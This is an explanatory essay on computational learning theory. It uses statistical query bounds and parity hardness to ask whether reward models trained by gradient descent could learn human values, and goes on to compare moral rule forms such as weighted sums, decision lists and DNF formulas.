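# Whether human values and other natural goals are as hard to learn as parity functions

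## Statistical queries, parities and why some functions give gradient descent no signal

A parity function outputs whether an even or odd number of certain bits in its input are set. It can be written in one line if the relevant bits are known, and linear algebra can identify those bits from a modest number of examples. But gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all modern neural networks, fails on parities over many bits, and this has been proved for its standard large-batch and noisy forms. Since the 1990s, learning theorists have used parities to distinguish the information in a dataset from what a given method can learn from it.

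The failure matters for human goals because developers now teach such goals to networks by example. Often they train a network called a reward model on human comparisons to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. If a verdict of "good" or "bad" depended on the features of a situation as a parity depends on its bits, gradient descent would learn almost nothing from those comparisons. But if the verdict consists of parts that each correlate with something simple, gradient descent could learn those parts. Few authors have framed the question this way, so much of the evidence is indirect. The mathematics of the hard case is better established.

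### Gradients as averages over examples

A neural network turns an input x into an output f(x; w), where w is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and a collection of labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label on one example, and the goal of training is to make the average loss small. For each weight, gradient descent computes how fast the average loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and each step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

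The training loss is an average over examples, so each entry in its gradient is also an average, over the same examples, of a quantity computed from a single input and its label. Misiakiewicz (2025), in *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, describes two versions of the gradient step. Full gradient descent averages over the whole training set, while stochastic gradient descent averages over a small batch drawn at random each time. The batch average equals the full average plus sampling error, which shrinks as the batch grows.

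Suppose the loss is the squared loss ½(y − f(x))², where y is the label and f(x) is the model's output. Let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight on one example is −(y − f(x))·g(x) = f(x)·g(x) − y·g(x). Only y·g(x) contains the label, so the labels affect the gradient for that weight only through the average of y·g(x). For two functions with values +1 and −1, this average product is their correlation. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always disagree, and zero if they agree half the time.

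Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s for learners that work with averages alone. Wong, in *Statistical Query Framework*, gives the standard definition. The learner picks a function ψ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives some number v that satisfies

|v − E[ψ(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

where E stands for the average over all inputs and their labels. The request is a statistical query, and the permitted error τ is its tolerance. The learner never gets to look at an individual example. Tolerance stands in for sampling error: an average over m examples typically misses the true value by something like 1/√m, so an answer within τ costs on the order of 1/τ² examples. For τ = 0.01 that is about 10,000.

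Gradient descent with large batches fits the statistical query model, with one query per weight at every step. Gradient descent with noisy gradients also fits, because the noise hides any average much smaller than the noise itself. When labels are +1 or −1 and the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, the model loses nothing by allowing only queries about correlations with the label. Wong splits any query into an average that ignores the label and a correlation of the form E[y·h(x)], and the learner can compute the first part without labels.

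### Why a parity hides from simple functions

If an unset bit is written as +1 and a set bit as −1, the parity of a group of bits is their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are set and −1 when an odd number are. In the sparse parity problem, the label is the parity of k hidden bits out of n. The inputs are uniform, meaning that all 2^n bit strings are equally likely.

The table compares the parity of three bits, x₁x₂x₃, with a function g that does not depend on x₃. Here g is −1 when x₁ and x₂ are both −1, and +1 otherwise.

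| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | parity | g | product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | − | + | − |
| + | − | + | − | + | − |
| + | − | − | + | + | + |
| − | + | + | − | + | − |
| − | + | − | + | + | + |
| − | − | + | + | − | − |
| − | − | − | − | − | + |

The last column has four pluses and four minuses, so the correlation is zero. The rows come in pairs that differ only in x₃. Within each pair, g stays the same and the parity flips, so the two products cancel. The same pairing shows that, for any number of bits, a function that ignores at least one of the parity's bits has zero correlation with it, and so does any sum of such functions. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no polynomial of degree below k has any correlation with a parity of k bits.

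The majority of three bits agrees with each of those bits on three quarters of inputs, a correlation of ½, so a learner can find all three relevant bits by querying single bits. This fails for the parity of three bits, which has zero correlation with every single bit and every pair of bits.

A guess with two of the three bits right scores exactly as badly as a guess with none right. For example, if there is a fourth bit and the learner guesses x₁x₂x₄ when the hidden parity is x₁x₂x₃, the product of the two is x₃x₄, because x₁ and x₂ each appear twice and cancel. That product averages to zero, so the guess is uncorrelated with the hidden parity. Any two different parities are uncorrelated for the same reason.

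The SQ dimension of a class of functions, for a given distribution of inputs, is the largest number N for which the class contains N functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/N and 1/N. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved the first lower bounds based on it in 1994. The class of all parities on n bits has SQ dimension 2^n, since any two of them have zero correlation. For parities of exactly k bits, the dimension is at least the number of ways to choose k bits out of n.

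### The lower bound

The proof that a large SQ dimension blocks learning is short for parities. It rests on Parseval's theorem, by which the squares of a function φ's correlations with all 2^n parities add up to the average of φ². That average is at most 1 if φ takes values between −1 and 1. Parseval's theorem can be read as the Pythagorean theorem in 2^n dimensions. A function on n bits is a list of 2^n values, so it is a vector in that space. The parities are 2^n vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, and the correlations are the coordinates of φ along them. For example, the majority of three bits has correlation ½ with each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, −½ with x₁x₂x₃, and zero with every other parity. The squares of the four nonzero correlations are ¼ each and add up to 1.

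Suppose a learner queries φ with tolerance τ. If m parities have correlations with φ of at least τ in absolute value, they contribute at least mτ² to the sum of squared correlations, which cannot exceed 1. So m is at most 1/τ². If the hidden parity is not among those m, its correlation with φ is within τ of 0, so "0" is a valid answer. A single query can therefore test at most 1/τ² candidates.

*SQ Learnability, Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* (Sharan, 2023) analyzes many queries by drawing the hidden parity at random from N candidates. As long as every answer is zero, the learner has no basis for adapting its next query, so its queries are in effect fixed from the start. After q queries it has tested at most q/τ² candidates, so the chance that any answer was informative is at most q/(τ²N). If none was, the zeros fit every untested candidate equally well. The learner's final guess is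 also a function, so by Parseval again it can correlate noticeably with only a few of the remaining candidates.

For n = 100 bits and τ = 0.01, one query tests at most 10,000 candidates. The last column gives the fewest queries that could test all the candidates, which is the number of candidates divided by 10,000.

| Hidden bits | Candidate parities | Queries needed to test them all |
|---|---|---|
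| 3 | 161,700 | about 16 |
| 10 | about 1.7 × 10^13 | about 1.7 × 10^9 |
| 20 | about 5.4 × 10^20 | about 5.4 × 10^16 |
| any number | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^26 |

With three hidden bits, the bound doesn't prevent learning. A learner can query each of the 161,700 triples and keep the one whose answer is not close to zero, which is the brute-force method Misiakiewicz describes. This method needs only on the order of k·log n examples, because the same examples can be used to test every candidate, but its computation grows like n^k. With ten hidden bits, a learner needs over a billion queries to cover the candidates, and one that stops at a million has at most about a 1-in-1,700 chance of getting even one informative answer.

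A large network can make a billion queries quickly, though. Each gradient step answers one query per weight, so a network with a million weights makes 1.7 billion queries in about 1,700 steps. The bound alone therefore does not rule out such a network learning a ten-bit parity. But the network would need luck in which queries its gradients make, because the count assumes that no two overlap. With twenty hidden bits, the same network needs at least 54 billion steps, and for a parity over an unknown number of bits, the number of steps is impractically large.

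The other way to make progress is to use more precise queries. A tolerance of one in a million lets each query test up to 10^12 candidates, but each answer then requires roughly 10^12 examples. Wong states that, for general parities, either the number of queries or the precision 1/τ has to grow exponentially with the number of bits.

### What the bound does not mean

The theorem limits learners that work from averages. The examples may still contain the information needed to identify the function, and for parities with correct labels, an ordinary algorithm can extract it.

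If bits are again written as 0 and 1, and wᵢ is 1 when bit i belongs to the hidden group and 0 when it doesn't, each labelled example is a linear equation in the unknowns w, with arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For example, an input of 110 with label 1 gives w₁ + w₂ = 1, 011 with label 1 gives w₂ + w₃ = 1, and 111 with label 0 gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives w₃ = 1, so w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1, and the hidden parity uses bits 1 and 3. For n bits, Gaussian elimination solves the equations systematically once it has about n independent examples. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a running time of order m·n² for m equations, so a computer can solve the problem for a hundred bits in a fraction of a second.

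The method succeeds because it treats each example as an exact, separate fact and combines a few of them at a time. Averaging over thousands of examples loses those individual facts. In principle, gradient descent can get around the bound by using very small batches, which involve much less averaging. In 2020 Abbe and Sandon, in *On the universality of deep learning*, proved that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can learn any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. They construct the starting network so that its updates emulate the other algorithm step by step. The construction does not depend on which parity is the target. For parities, it uses a network of size about n² with on the order of log n layers.

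Their notion of cross-predictability explains why the size of the batch matters. It is the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class, measured on the m examples in a batch. For parities it comes to

1/m + (1 − 1/m)/2^n.

With a single example the value is 1, because two parities either agree or disagree on that example. It falls to about 0.0001 with 10,000 examples and to 1/2^n with the full distribution. Abbe and Sandon show that the guarantee for their specially built networks no longer holds when the gradients are exact over the full distribution, or when they are computed from large enough batches of fresh examples.

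It is doubtful that this result helps much with ordinary training. It tolerates only a little noise: each weight may be off by up to 1/(n²T) at each of T steps, which is one part in a hundred million for 100 bits and 10,000 steps. Abbe and Sandon remark that there may be no practical reason to use their construction in place of the algorithm it emulates. They also note that a random starting network gives no advantage on any particular parity, because it treats all the input bits alike. The result is best read as showing that the claim "No network trained by gradient descent can learn parities" is false without further conditions. The claim must specify noise or large batches. It must also specify a class of possible targets, since someone who already knows the target can build it into the network from the start.

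### Parities with noisy labels

Human judgments contain errors, as do the labels in learning parity with noise, where each label flips independently with some probability η below one half. Gaussian elimination then fails, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. With η = 0.1, the sum of twenty equations is correct only about 50.6 per cent of the time.

Sharan shows that on the order of n/(1 − 2η)² noisy examples are still enough to identify the hidden parity, because the right candidate fits clearly more than half of the labels and every wrong candidate fits about half. But finding the right one among 2^n candidates is hard. The best general method that Sharan reports, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time of about 2^(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exhaustive search. It is not an SQ algorithm, and on parities confined to a small known block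 of bits it runs in polynomial time where every SQ algorithm fails. So even with noise, the SQ bound applies only to SQ algorithms, not to all algorithms.

Sparse noisy parities are somewhat easier. Enumerating every set of k bits out of n takes about n-choose-k steps, and *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* reports that earlier methods require at least n-choose-(k/2). For 100 bits and ten hidden ones, this lowers the count from 1.7 × 10^13 to about 75 million, before other factors. But the exponent of n grows in proportion to k, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* reports no algorithm that avoids this.

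It is only a conjecture that no efficient method exists for general noisy parities. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute a similar kind of conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999 and concerns how long it must take to decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many results built on it still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis. The new algorithms solve a different problem, and the noisy parity conjecture seems to have held so far. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (September 2026) still relies on the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman for a subexponential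 running time. Much modern cryptography rests on a close relative of noisy parity called learning with errors. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement in November that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream systems, though it did find a quantum algorithm for some structured versions.

Cryptographers would like to prove that typical noisy parities are hard, assuming only that some other problem is hard in the worst case. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central open question. The SQ bound requires no hardness assumption. Its proof uses Parseval's theorem and some counting, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability or noisy parity could not overturn it.

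### Weak and strong learning

For goals, it matters a lot whether a learner never beats chance or beats it and then stalls. Weak learning means doing slightly better than chance. For balanced labels, this is an error of at most ½ − γ, where the advantage γ may be small but must not shrink exponentially as inputs get longer. Strong learning means getting the error as low as one likes. Noisy or large-batch gradient descent fails even at weak learning on a large class of parities.

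SQ dimension mainly measures weak learnability. The lower bound covers classes with a huge dimension, and Sharan proves the converse for a small dimension s. The learner takes a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class, which has at most s members, and queries the correlation of each with the target. At least one must correlate with the target, positively or negatively, since otherwise the target could be added to the set. That function or its negation has an error of at most ½ − 1/(s + 1). With s = 100, the guaranteed advantage over random guessing is only about one percentage point.

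Some functions can be learned weakly but no better. Suppose that the label equals x₂ when x₁ = +1, and equals a parity of twenty hidden bits among the rest when x₁ = −1. Always predicting x₂ is correct on all inputs with x₁ = +1 and on half of the others, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. A single query about x₂ reveals this. Any further improvement requires learning the parity, to which the full lower bound applies.

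Boosting is a general way to turn weak learners into strong ones. It retrains the learner repeatedly, each time with more weight on the inputs it got wrong, then combines the results. But it requires a learner that beats chance under every reweighting of the inputs. In the example, the reweighting soon concentrates on inputs with x₁ = −1, where no averaging method beats chance. A reward model that agrees with people three times in four may therefore be on its way to learning their goal, or it may already have learned all it can from its training signal.

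### Two candidate answers about human goals

The goals people care about might be like parities over many features. Whether an outcome is good would then depend jointly on many conditions. Changing any one of them could reverse the verdict, and no smaller group of them would correlate with it. People could still label every example correctly, but a network trained on large batches of their labels would do about as well as one trained on random labels.

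The other possibility is that human goals consist of parts that each correlate with something simple. For example, pain usually makes an outcome worse, and keeping a promise usually makes it better. Gradient descent would then have a signal to start from. Once the network had learned the easier parts, the harder ones might provide a signal of their own, or they might provide none, like the parity that remains after the network learns x₂. Neither answer can be assessed for "human values" in the abstract, because correlation depends on the specific functions and the distribution of inputs.

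## Why human values have a query dimension only relative to a class, inputs and features

The SQ dimension is defined for a class of functions under a given distribution of inputs. A class containing a single function has dimension one, and a learner for that class can output the function without making any queries. This works for every function, including the parity of all the bits in an input. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, call this trivial and meaningless learning. Parities are hard for averaging methods only when the learner does not know which parity is the target.

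The SQ dimension is a property of a set of possible functions, and people's actual values are only one function. So "human values have a high SQ dimension" has to mean that the learner, before it has any labels, faces a large set of possible value functions that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. If every two candidates agree on 90 per cent of situations, their correlation is 0.8. The SQ dimension is then one however many candidates there are, because a dimension of two already requires a pair with correlation at most ½.

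A small dimension guarantees only weak learning, however, and the rest of the function may be as hard to learn as the parity left over after x₂ in the earlier example. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives a class in which each function is true if the first bit is set or if a certain parity is true. All members agree whenever the first bit is set, so the dimension is tiny. But the strong SQ dimension, a variant that measures how hard it is to reach low error, grows exponentially with the number of bits. Possible human values could also share a part that is easy to learn while the remainder is hard to learn.

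A learner may also consider some candidates more likely than others. Boix-Adserà's *Average-case statistical query algorithms* therefore draws the target from a probability distribution over functions and uses cross-predictability, the same average squared correlation as Abbe and Sandon. A high average doesn't guarantee that the target is easy to find. In one of the paper's examples, half of the candidates are parities and the other half are functions that equal −1 on every input but one. Two random draws both come from the second half a quarter of the time, and then they agree on almost every input, so the average is about ¼. But half of the time the target is a parity, which is still just as hard to find.

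### The class of candidates

The widest class that could matter contains all the values humans might have had if their history had gone differently. The class for a reward model is usually narrower, because developers build the model from a language model already trained to predict large amounts of human text. This pretraining rules out many candidates. For example, if the target is a parity over an unknown subset of 100 features, there are 2^100 candidates. If pretraining has already identified the only ten features that matter, 1,024 candidates remain, and a learner can query them one by one.

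*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much must still be specified after pretraining. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance, and estimates it for learners with access to a pretrained model. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. After post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour, less than a kilobyte could be enough.

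None of these tasks is a value judgment, though, and a class of short programs can still have a high SQ dimension. Specifying one subset of 100 features takes 100 bits, or about 13 bytes, yet the class of parities over such subsets has dimension 2^100. So even if pretraining left only a kilobyte of information about human values to learn, no averaging method could feasibly search the remaining candidates if they were nearly uncorrelated with one another.

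### The inputs

Reyzin notes that when theorists give an SQ dimension without naming a distribution, they mean its largest value over all distributions. For parities, the uniform distribution gives that maximum. Real situations are far from uniform, because their features tend to occur together.

Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃, and x₁ and x₂ always agree in real cases. Their product is then always +1, so the label is simply x₃, and a single query finds it. If they agree in only 90 per cent of cases, independently of x₃, their product averages 0.8, so x₃ still has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. But a learner that predicts x₃ is wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ, so its error rate rises if the distribution changes and they differ more often.

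Independent features also help if each one usually takes the same value. If each bit has average μ, the product of a k-bit parity and one of its own bits reduces to a product of k − 1 bits, which averages μ^(k−1). The product of the parity and an irrelevant bit has k + 1 bits and averages μ^(k+1). The table shows both correlations for a parity of ten bits.

| Share of inputs with a given bit at +1 | Correlation of a relevant bit with the label | Correlation of an irrelevant bit |
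|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| 95% | 0.387 | 0.314 |

At 90 per cent, a learner that queries each bit with a tolerance of 0.01 can tell the relevant bits from the others. Medvedev and colleagues deliberately choose biased training inputs to create this gap and make parities learnable, but everyday situations may have such biases anyway.

### The features

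A parity of raw bits is a single coordinate for a learner that already computes it as one of its features. Similarly, whether a story describes a betrayal is a very complicated function of its letters, but it may be a single feature for a network that has learned to read.

Even partial features can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) considers a parity of three bits in which the learner is given one intermediate bit, leaving only a parity of two bits. For inputs of length L, the paper estimates that this reduces the number of examples needed from about L² to about L, ignoring smaller factors.

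Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, ask how rich a network's starting features must be for an unknown target to show up in its gradients. Their learners leave the first layer unchanged when all the gradient answers are zero. For D inputs, tolerance τ and a class of SQ dimension d, the starting features must span on the order of dτ²/D² independent directions. A parity of k bits needs only on the order of k neurons once the relevant bits are known.

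For k = 4 hidden bits out of D = 100, starting with all 161,700 parities of three bits is enough. If the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄, one of the starting features is x₁x₂x₃. Its product with the label is x₄, so the gradient for a weight that connects x₄ to this feature is large. Singh and colleagues also show that more precise answers can replace these features, and that a handful of neurons is enough if the answers are accurate to about D^(−(k−1)/2). Here that means an error of about one in a thousand, which requires on the order of a million examples.

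Pretraining does not supply such features automatically, because it can provide only what gradient descent is able to learn from text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) offers the intuition that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs exponentially many steps to form a parity feature, so a pretrained one would face the same barrier. But people often write about cruelty, fairness and betrayal, so a language model could plausibly have features close to a moral verdict, perhaps even a single direction in its internal activity.

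### When one fixed target is hard

The SQ bound does not explain why standard networks fail to learn the parity of all the input bits, even when there are only a few dozen. This parity is one fixed function, so it is trivial in SQ terms. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that any explanation must therefore depend on the learner as well as the target.

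Abbe and Boix-Adserà's *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) explains this partly by the symmetry of ordinary networks. In a fully connected network, every input bit feeds into every neuron of the first layer, and the initial weights for all bits come from the same distribution, so renaming the bits doesn't change how well the network can learn. A network that can learn the parity of bits 1 to 20 out of 100 can learn the parity of any other twenty bits equally well. There are about 5.4 × 10^20 such sets of twenty bits, so the lower bound for the whole class also applies to that single parity.

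If positive and negative initial weights are equally likely, the argument also covers flipping bits. Abbe and Boix-Adserà use this to show that, on uniform inputs, such networks can weakly learn a function with noisy gradient descent only if it has a noticeable correlation with some parity of very few bits or of nearly all of them. Two layers are enough to weakly learn these functions, and adding more layers does not make any others weakly learnable.

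The bit-flipping argument also applies to stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, which the SQ bound does not cover. It shows that fully connected networks with symmetric initial weights cannot efficiently learn the sum of the bits modulo 8 from noisy labels, assuming that learning parity with noise is hard.

The symmetry argument has limited force for human values. It requires inputs whose distribution stays the same when the bits are renamed or flipped, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data rarely have this property. A pretrained network isn't symmetric either, since its weights already treat different inputs differently.

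The argument also fails for the parity of all the bits, which stays the same when the bits are renamed. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2022) compares the target with the network directly. For each neuron, it takes the squared correlation between the neuron's output and the target, averaged over the random initial weights. The largest of these averages is the initial alignment, which anyone with labelled examples can estimate without knowing the target. If it is negligible, noisy gradient descent on a fully connected network of reasonable size cannot even weakly learn the target. But the proof covers only a version of the target with extra irrelevant input bits, so it also leaves out the parity of all the bits.

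### The same parity from two random starts

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that the outcome for this parity depends on the initial weights. They trained two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. They used the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the label and the network's output. They compared first-layer weights that each started at +1 or −1 with equal probability with weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

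The ±1 weights work because the weighted sum happens to determine the parity, up to a sign that is fixed for each neuron. If the weight and the bit have opposite signs in m of the d positions, the sum is d − 2m, and the product of all the bits is the product of all the weights times (−1)^m. The correlation between a neuron's output and the parity is on the order of 1/√d, which is easily large enough to measure. With about d² neurons whose output is capped, a single full gradient step on the output weights gives perfect accuracy with high probability.

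With Gaussian weights, flipping different bits changes the sum by different amounts, and this relationship disappears. Shoshani and Shamir consider a neuron that outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. They prove that its average squared correlation with a parity of k bits is below 6·e^(−k/4), which is about 8 × 10^−11 for 100 bits.

The theorems place conditions on noise in both the initial weights and the gradients. Learning from ±1 weights still succeeds if Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1/d is added to the initial weights. It fails once that standard deviation exceeds some constant, and what happens in between is an open question. The capped network tolerates gradient noise on the order of 1/d, while the proof that learning fails from Gaussian weights covers any gradient noise that is not exponentially small or large in d.

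The failure follows from a more general theorem about what Abbe and colleagues call gradient alignment. This is the average squared distance between the gradient on the true labels and the gradient on random labels. Suppose it is at most a, and stays so when random perturbations as large as the accumulated gradient noise are added to the initial weights. After T steps with gradient noise s, the accuracy is then at most

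½ + T√a/(2s).

With a = 10^−20, 100,000 steps and s = 0.01, the network can beat chance by at most 0.05 percentage points. The theorem applies to any input distribution and any network with a linear output layer, but only for the correlation loss.

Experiments suggest that the pattern extends further. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 bits, using batches of 64 examples and a more common loss. Accuracy fell as they added more noise to the initial ±1 weights. At standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the networks still learned something, but not with longer inputs. Drawing the initial weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, or setting some of them to zero, also prevented learning. The ±1 start therefore seems to work because it happens to suit this particular target.

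Shoshani and Shamir prove that noisy gradient descent from Gaussian weights fails on every sufficiently large fixed parity, again for a two-layer network and the correlation loss. Their constants are loose, because with 1,000 hidden neurons and noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem applies only to parities of more than 1,100 bits, although training already fails at 50. They conjecture that the difficulty extends to a very broad range of networks.

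A network built to suit the target can also have a poor starting point. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyzes a tree-shaped network that can represent the parity of all n bits exactly. The paper rules out local minima of minimum norm that are worse than the best solution. But at a point where every weight is ½, any downhill path has order at least n/2, so the loss is extremely flat there.

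### A precise form of the question

A reward model starts from pretrained weights, so a useful bound must allow any starting point. An appendix to *On the non-universality of deep learning* gives a bound that assumes no symmetry and holds for any network and any initial weights, as long as these do not depend on which candidate is the target. Pretrained weights do depend on human values, because people wrote the text they were trained on. But we can account for this by restricting the class to value functions that are still plausible given the pretrained weights.

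Let f be a value function drawn from these candidates, and let α be a baseline, such as the verdicts that all the candidates share and the network learns easily. Let C be the largest average squared correlation that any single function, scaled to have an average square of 1, can have with the remainder f − α. Training takes k steps of size η, with the network's gradients capped at length R and noise of standard deviation σ added to each weight. The probability that its squared loss ends up at least ε below the baseline's is at most

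ηR√(kC)/(2σ) + C/ε.

For parities of 20 out of 100 bits, with a baseline of zero, C is 1/(5.4 × 10^20). If ηR = 2σ, a million steps have about a 1-in-23-million chance of a noticeable improvement. If C is 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 after 100 steps, so it rules nothing out.

For human values, the class is the set of value functions that are still plausible given what a pretrained network has learned, the inputs are the situations that people actually judge, and the features are the network's own. The question is whether anything the network can readily compute still correlates noticeably with what is left of those functions once their easy, shared part is removed. If so, gradient descent can learn a little more, and the same question applies to what remains. For a reward model trained on 100,000 independent comparisons, a correlation is noticeable if it is well above 0.003, the typical sampling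 error.

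## Theory: how hard rules with exceptions and combinatorial conditions are

Whether anything still correlates with the part of a goal that a network has yet to learn depends partly on the goal's logical form. Suppose that a situation has n features, each present or absent, and that a moral rule labels it acceptable or unacceptable. Learning theorists have studied several classes of functions that correspond to familiar kinds of moral rule:

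- A weighted sum adds up points for and against, and approves if the total passes a threshold.
- A decision list goes through conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that applies settles the verdict.
- A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question.
- A DNF formula (short for "disjunctive normal form") gives a verdict if at least one of several combinations of features is present. For example, an act might be wrong if it is a lie told for gain, or a harm done without consent.
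- A k-junta is any rule at all that depends on only k of the n features.

The table gives the SQ dimension of each class when all combinations of features are equally likely. The constant c is positive.

| Form of rule | SQ dimension | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | between n + 1 and 2(n + 1)² | at most about 20,400 |
| Decision list with one feature per condition | below 2(n + 1)² | at most about 20,400 |
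| Decision tree with up to n leaves | at least n^(c log n) | at least 1.2 billion |
| DNF with up to n combinations | at least n^(c log n) | at least 1.2 billion |
| k-junta | about n^k for a fixed k | at least 1.7 × 10^13 for k = 10 |

The large values all come from parities. Trees, DNF formulas and juntas can express parities of several features, while weighted sums and simple decision lists cannot.

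### Weighted sums

Sherstov proved in *Halfspace Matrices* that weighted sums of n features have an SQ dimension below 2(n + 1)² under every distribution of inputs. A similar bound holds for weighted sums of any n fixed functions of the input, including a final layer trained on a network's existing features. Boosting can turn weak learning of these sums into strong learning, because some weak learner works under every reweighting of the inputs.

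This guarantee assumes that some weighted sum fits the verdicts, apart from random errors. If people follow a weighted sum in most cases and something else in the rest, even finding the best weighted sum can be hard. Suppose the label is the parity x₁x₂x₃. The best weighted sum is the opposite of the majority of those three bits, which is right 75 per cent of the time. A learner that found this sum would also know which bits the parity uses, so finding the best weighted sum can be as hard as finding a parity.

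*A Near-optimal SQ Lower Bound for Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Boolean Halfspaces* (2026) proves a lower bound for an easier version of this problem, in which the learner competes only with weighted sums that still do well after each feature flips with probability σ. The SQ complexity of getting within ε of the best such error is at least n raised to a power on the order of log(1 + σ/ε²)/σ, and this power grows as ε shrinks. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) proves that an SQ learner cannot find the best-fitting rule of the form "acceptable only if all of these features are present" with polynomially many queries.

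### Exceptions in a fixed order

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced decision lists and described them as a general pattern with exceptions. The exceptions come early in the list and the general pattern comes last. For example, people might think that a promise should be kept unless keeping it would seriously harm someone, but that it should still be kept if that person has agreed in advance to bear any harm. As a list, this is:

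1. If the person has agreed to bear any harm, keep the promise.
2. Otherwise, if keeping it would cause serious harm, break it.
3. Otherwise, keep it.

Rules like this always give a learner some signal. Let the verdict f be +1 for "keep" and −1 for "break". Suppose the first condition applies with probability p and leads to the verdict v. Let c be +1 when that condition applies and −1 when it does not, and let r be the amount that all the other situations contribute to the average verdict. Then

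E[f] = pv + r and E[f·c] = pv − r.

E[f] is the verdict's correlation with a constant, and E[f·c] is its correlation with the first condition. They add up to 2pv, which has absolute value 2p, so at least one has absolute value p or more. In the promise example, if the two conditions are independent and each applies half the time, both correlations are ½.

If the first condition is very rare, the guaranteed correlation is very small, but the condition also affects few verdicts. Without it, the list starts with the next condition, and the same argument applies to that one. Putting the rare condition back changes any correlation by at most 2p. If all the conditions together are rare, the default verdict is nearly always right.

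Sherstov's bound also covers decision lists, because every decision list can be written as a weighted sum, and the bound holds however often each condition applies. The promise rule, for example, adds 4 points for keeping the promise if the person has agreed to bear any harm, subtracts 2 if there would be serious harm, and always adds 1. Each number of points is larger than the later ones combined, so the first condition that applies decides.

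Rivest's algorithm learns the whole list by finding a condition for which all matching examples have the same label. It adds that condition and label to the list, removes the matching examples, and repeats with the rest. An early choice cannot prevent a later one, because a list that fits all the examples also fits those that remain. A learner that works from averages can do nearly the same thing by measuring how often each label occurs when a condition applies and no earlier one does. It cannot measure this for very rare groups of cases, but these add little to the error. Rivest left open whether decision lists can be learned when some labels are randomly wrong. The averaging version can learn them, because any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also learnable when labels flip at random, a result Reyzin credits to Kearns.

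The order of the exceptions thus adds little difficulty, but the number of possible conditions can add a lot. With 100 features, 200 conditions test whether a single feature is present or absent, about 1.3 million combine up to three such tests, and about 1.9 × 10^16 combine up to ten. Rivest shows that a list whose conditions combine k features can express a parity of k features, using one item for each of the 2^(k−1) combinations with an odd number of features present. A list of exceptions is therefore easy to learn if the learner already has a feature for each condition, as a pretrained language model may.

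### Trees, combinations and juntas

A decision tree can compute a parity of k features by testing all of them on every branch, which takes 2^k leaves. A DNF formula can compute it with one term for each of the 2^(k−1) combinations in which an odd number of the features are present. For three features, these are the three combinations with only one feature present and the one with all three.

A tree with n leaves can therefore express any parity of log₂ n features. With 100 features, a tree with 64 leaves can express each of the 1.2 billion parities of six features. With 1,024 features, a tree with 1,024 leaves can express each of the roughly 3.3 × 10^23 parities of ten features. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* uses the large number of parities to prove that no polynomial number of queries suffices to learn polynomial-size trees or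 DNF formulas on uniform inputs, even weakly.

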